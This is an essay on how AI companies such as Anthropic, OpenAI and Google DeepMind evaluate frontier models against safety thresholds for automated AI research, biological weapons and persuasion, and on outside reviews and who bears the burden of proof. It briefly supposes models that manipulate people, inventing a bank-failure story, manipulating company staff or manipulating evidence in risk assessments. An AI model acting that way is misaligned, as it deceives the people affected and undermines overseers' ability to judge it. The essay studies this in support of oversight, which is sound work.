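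A randomised experiment can avoid some of these problems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. METR could score the result with a clock only because it had chosen the task in advance. The experiment gives much better evidence of how fast people carry out a research task than a survey would, but it doesn't measure how well they choose one.

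### Tests that models pass too soon

Anthropic's experience suggests that scorable research tests trigger too early. In February 2026, the company decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). By August its best task-based tests had saturated, according to a blog post about the company's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence.

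If passing those tests had been enough to cross the threshold, Anthropic would have had to treat its models as able to replace its researchers when they were not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions for approved users.

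The bottleneck may be easing, however. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach a standard METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

### Measuring the pace of progress instead

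Anthropic's policy also allows the research threshold to be met without anyone scoring research judgement. The company need only "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate, making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, effective scale would grow ninefold in that year and 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

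Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest it saw over at least three generations of models when AI contributed little to research, and with the pace it would expect now without AI's help. Automation, and not just factors such as more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Checking whether the pace of progress has doubled is a clever way around the scoring problem. If poor research judgement severely held back progress, the pace would not double, however well models could write code. Anthropic can therefore observe the effect of poor judgement without measuring research judgement directly.

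But someone still has to measure progress, and that again involves tasks that can be scored. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

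METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, applies to "well-specified tasks". If ability at tasks without agreed scoring had kept improving at its old pace and counted for half of overall capability, overall capability would have improved only 1.5 times as fast as before. Excluding those tasks could therefore also make this threshold trigger too early.

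The threshold is also less definite than the number two suggests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July, although catastrophic risk from its models was low at the time. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, interpreted METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

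These people would presumably agree on how to mark any benchmark question. They could still disagree about the threshold because it also depends on what would have happened without AI and how much of the change AI caused. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Waiting for clearer numbers delays warnings, because benchmarks show how fast research was going when the company built the models. On 10 November Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Nobody can score such a forecast until the future models exist, so a company that accepted only evidence with agreed scoring could not have made the determination when Anthropic did.

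### Biology, where few people can judge

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and use them. It crosses the higher one, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it from design to deployment in place of a leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps only hundreds.

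Evaluators cannot test this directly, because doing so would mean making the weapon. They can mark a model's answers to biology questions and watch how people use it on harmless laboratory work, but they then have to judge how far the results carry over to weapons work. Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

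Tests of knowledge may at first indicate that a model has crossed a safety threshold when it has not, because a model can know what a specialist knows without being able to tell which of several approaches will work. A few years later, the same tests can fail to identify a model that does have the specialist's judgement, because its predecessor already answered nearly all the questions correctly and the scores have almost no room to rise.

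Expert judges could look for that change, but Anthropic would have to recruit them from the few hundred people whose skill, under the threshold's terms, the model might replace. A small panel could make large errors. Results for models tested before and after May 2026 may not be comparable either, because Anthropic revised the wording of the higher threshold that month to track the danger better.

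### Persuasion as the danger itself

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, included persuasion among the dangers the company tested its models for. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and kept three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI explained that it now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It described the tracked categories as areas where it has "mature evaluations".

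Requiring a danger to be measurable comes close to excluding dangers without agreed scoring, and a company that follows this rule may stop looking for them. But persuasion could also have failed other conditions, since propaganda usually works slowly and people who believed it can change their minds. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

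Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already measured persuasion. For the 2024 GPT-4o system card, it compared how much model-written and human-written text changed readers' political opinions. The model's text was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons but not overall, and OpenAI rated the risk as medium. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the change downgraded and excluded key areas of risk.

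Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It said that the addition built on its research into how generative AI can manipulate people, and that it would keep investing in ways to understand and measure the risk. DeepMind adopted the threshold while it was still working out how to test for it, whereas OpenAI tracks dangers for which it already has mature tests. OpenAI's approach avoids thresholds that nobody knows how to apply, but DeepMind's gives its staff a reason to develop the missing test.

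Part of that test can be scored. Suppose two models each talk to 100 volunteers about their savings, and each persuades ten of them to move their money to another bank. One model gives accurate information about fees, and the other invents a story that the first bank is about to fail. Counting the volunteers who moved their money would give both models the same score. Judges who read the conversations would readily agree that the invented story was manipulative. They might still disagree about a third model that told no lies but flattered the volunteers shamelessly.

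A company that tests only mathematics, science and programming could miss a large increase in a model's ability to manipulate people. Even if the model's test scores also rose, they would not show whether it had become good enough at manipulation to be dangerous. OpenAI's investigations of misuse are a slow check, because they can find harm only after people have started to use the model. That may be acceptable for propaganda, which the company can act against as it spreads. The investigations are less reassuring if the model is manipulating the company's own staff, because they are the people who would have to notice the problem.

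Persuasiveness can also undermine the other judged tests, because judges may overrate a weak research proposal if the model that wrote it is persuasive. Evaluators who depend on human judges therefore have an extra reason to measure persuasion. To address a related problem, Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

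### Companies as judges of their own models

Supporters of exclusion can object that this judgement lets companies decide in their own favour. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Zinner reports that METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how much research had accelerated.

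Companies don't always judge in their own favour. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold just as it was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic may have made its statement partly for legal reasons, because investors can sue a company whose prospectus hides a serious risk. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If legal liability did prompt the statement, it did so even though there was no agreed scoring.

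Scorable thresholds would not stop a company from later changing what it has to do when a model reaches them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It then revised the policy four more times by July. OpenAI's 2025 changes also left room to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025).

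### Outside panels

Outside reviewers can reduce a company's control over the verdict if they see enough and can publish what they find. METR's investigation at Anthropic is the most thorough example so far. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

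Other reviews have been narrower. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own, one of which required open-ended research and a written report. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, although it made no redactions.

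Anthropic's policy sensibly requires reviewers to have relevant expertise, and bars them and their organisation from having a financial interest in the company. But a full outside review is compulsory only when Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report and has itself concluded that a model in it crosses the research threshold. If the company wrongly concludes that no model has crossed, it doesn't have to commission the review that might correct the mistake, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can still ask for one. A trigger that doesn't depend on the company's judgement would be better, and scorable tests are useful for this.

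### Scorable tests as early warnings

A scorable test makes a good early warning when models need the tested skill to be dangerous. For example, if a model can't keep a training script running, a company doesn't need a panel to decide whether it could replace a research team. Passing the test shows only that the model needs further evaluation, so the company should then pay for judged tests and an outside review. A test that triggers too early does little harm when used this way, because it leads only to more evaluation.

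Anthropic's policy already says it could add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. An older version had a similar test, a set of tasks that take an expert between two and eight hours. Such tests can give useful warning. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached its research threshold, nine months before it announced that they had reached the current one. However, a test gives no warning once every new model passes it, so evaluators have to keep building harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that research abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

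For persuasion, the warning could be that more than a set number of volunteers change their minds after talking with a model. Judges would then read the conversations to see how the model had persuaded them. A company could run this test on every model and pay judges only for those that exceed the set number.

### Who has to prove what

Neither panels nor early warnings settle what a company should do when the judges disagree. It depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, F the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and M the cost of failing to add necessary ones. Adding safeguards has an expected cost from error of (1 − p) × F, and not adding them has one of p × M. The company should therefore add them whenever

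p > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should add the extra safeguards whenever the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is above 5%. To release a model without them, it would have to show that the probability was below 5%. A panel in which three out of ten experts thought the model had crossed the threshold would hardly show this, even though a majority thought it had not.

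This puts the burden of proof on the developer and makes disagreement between judges a reason for caution. OpenAI applied the same principle when it acted because it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic recommends requiring developers to make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but says it can't commit on its own to following all its recommendations.

Under this rule, safeguards could become permanent, because a developer may never be able to prove that a model lacks a skill nobody can score. The developer and its reviewers should agree in advance on what evidence would be enough to lift them, such as a named panel's verdict on a fixed set of tasks. F can also be large. Strict safeguards on biology, for example, hinder researchers trying to cure diseases, so the 5% figure would be far too low for some dangers.

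Someone must also judge whether the developer's argument is strong enough, and a developer that judges its own argument does not really bear a burden of proof. Anthropic's policy states that third parties should ideally make this decision for all leading developers. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, Anthropic's chief executive proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Such evaluators could see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public report. But the company would still make the final decision unless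 the law also gave the evaluators or a regulator the power to reject its argument.
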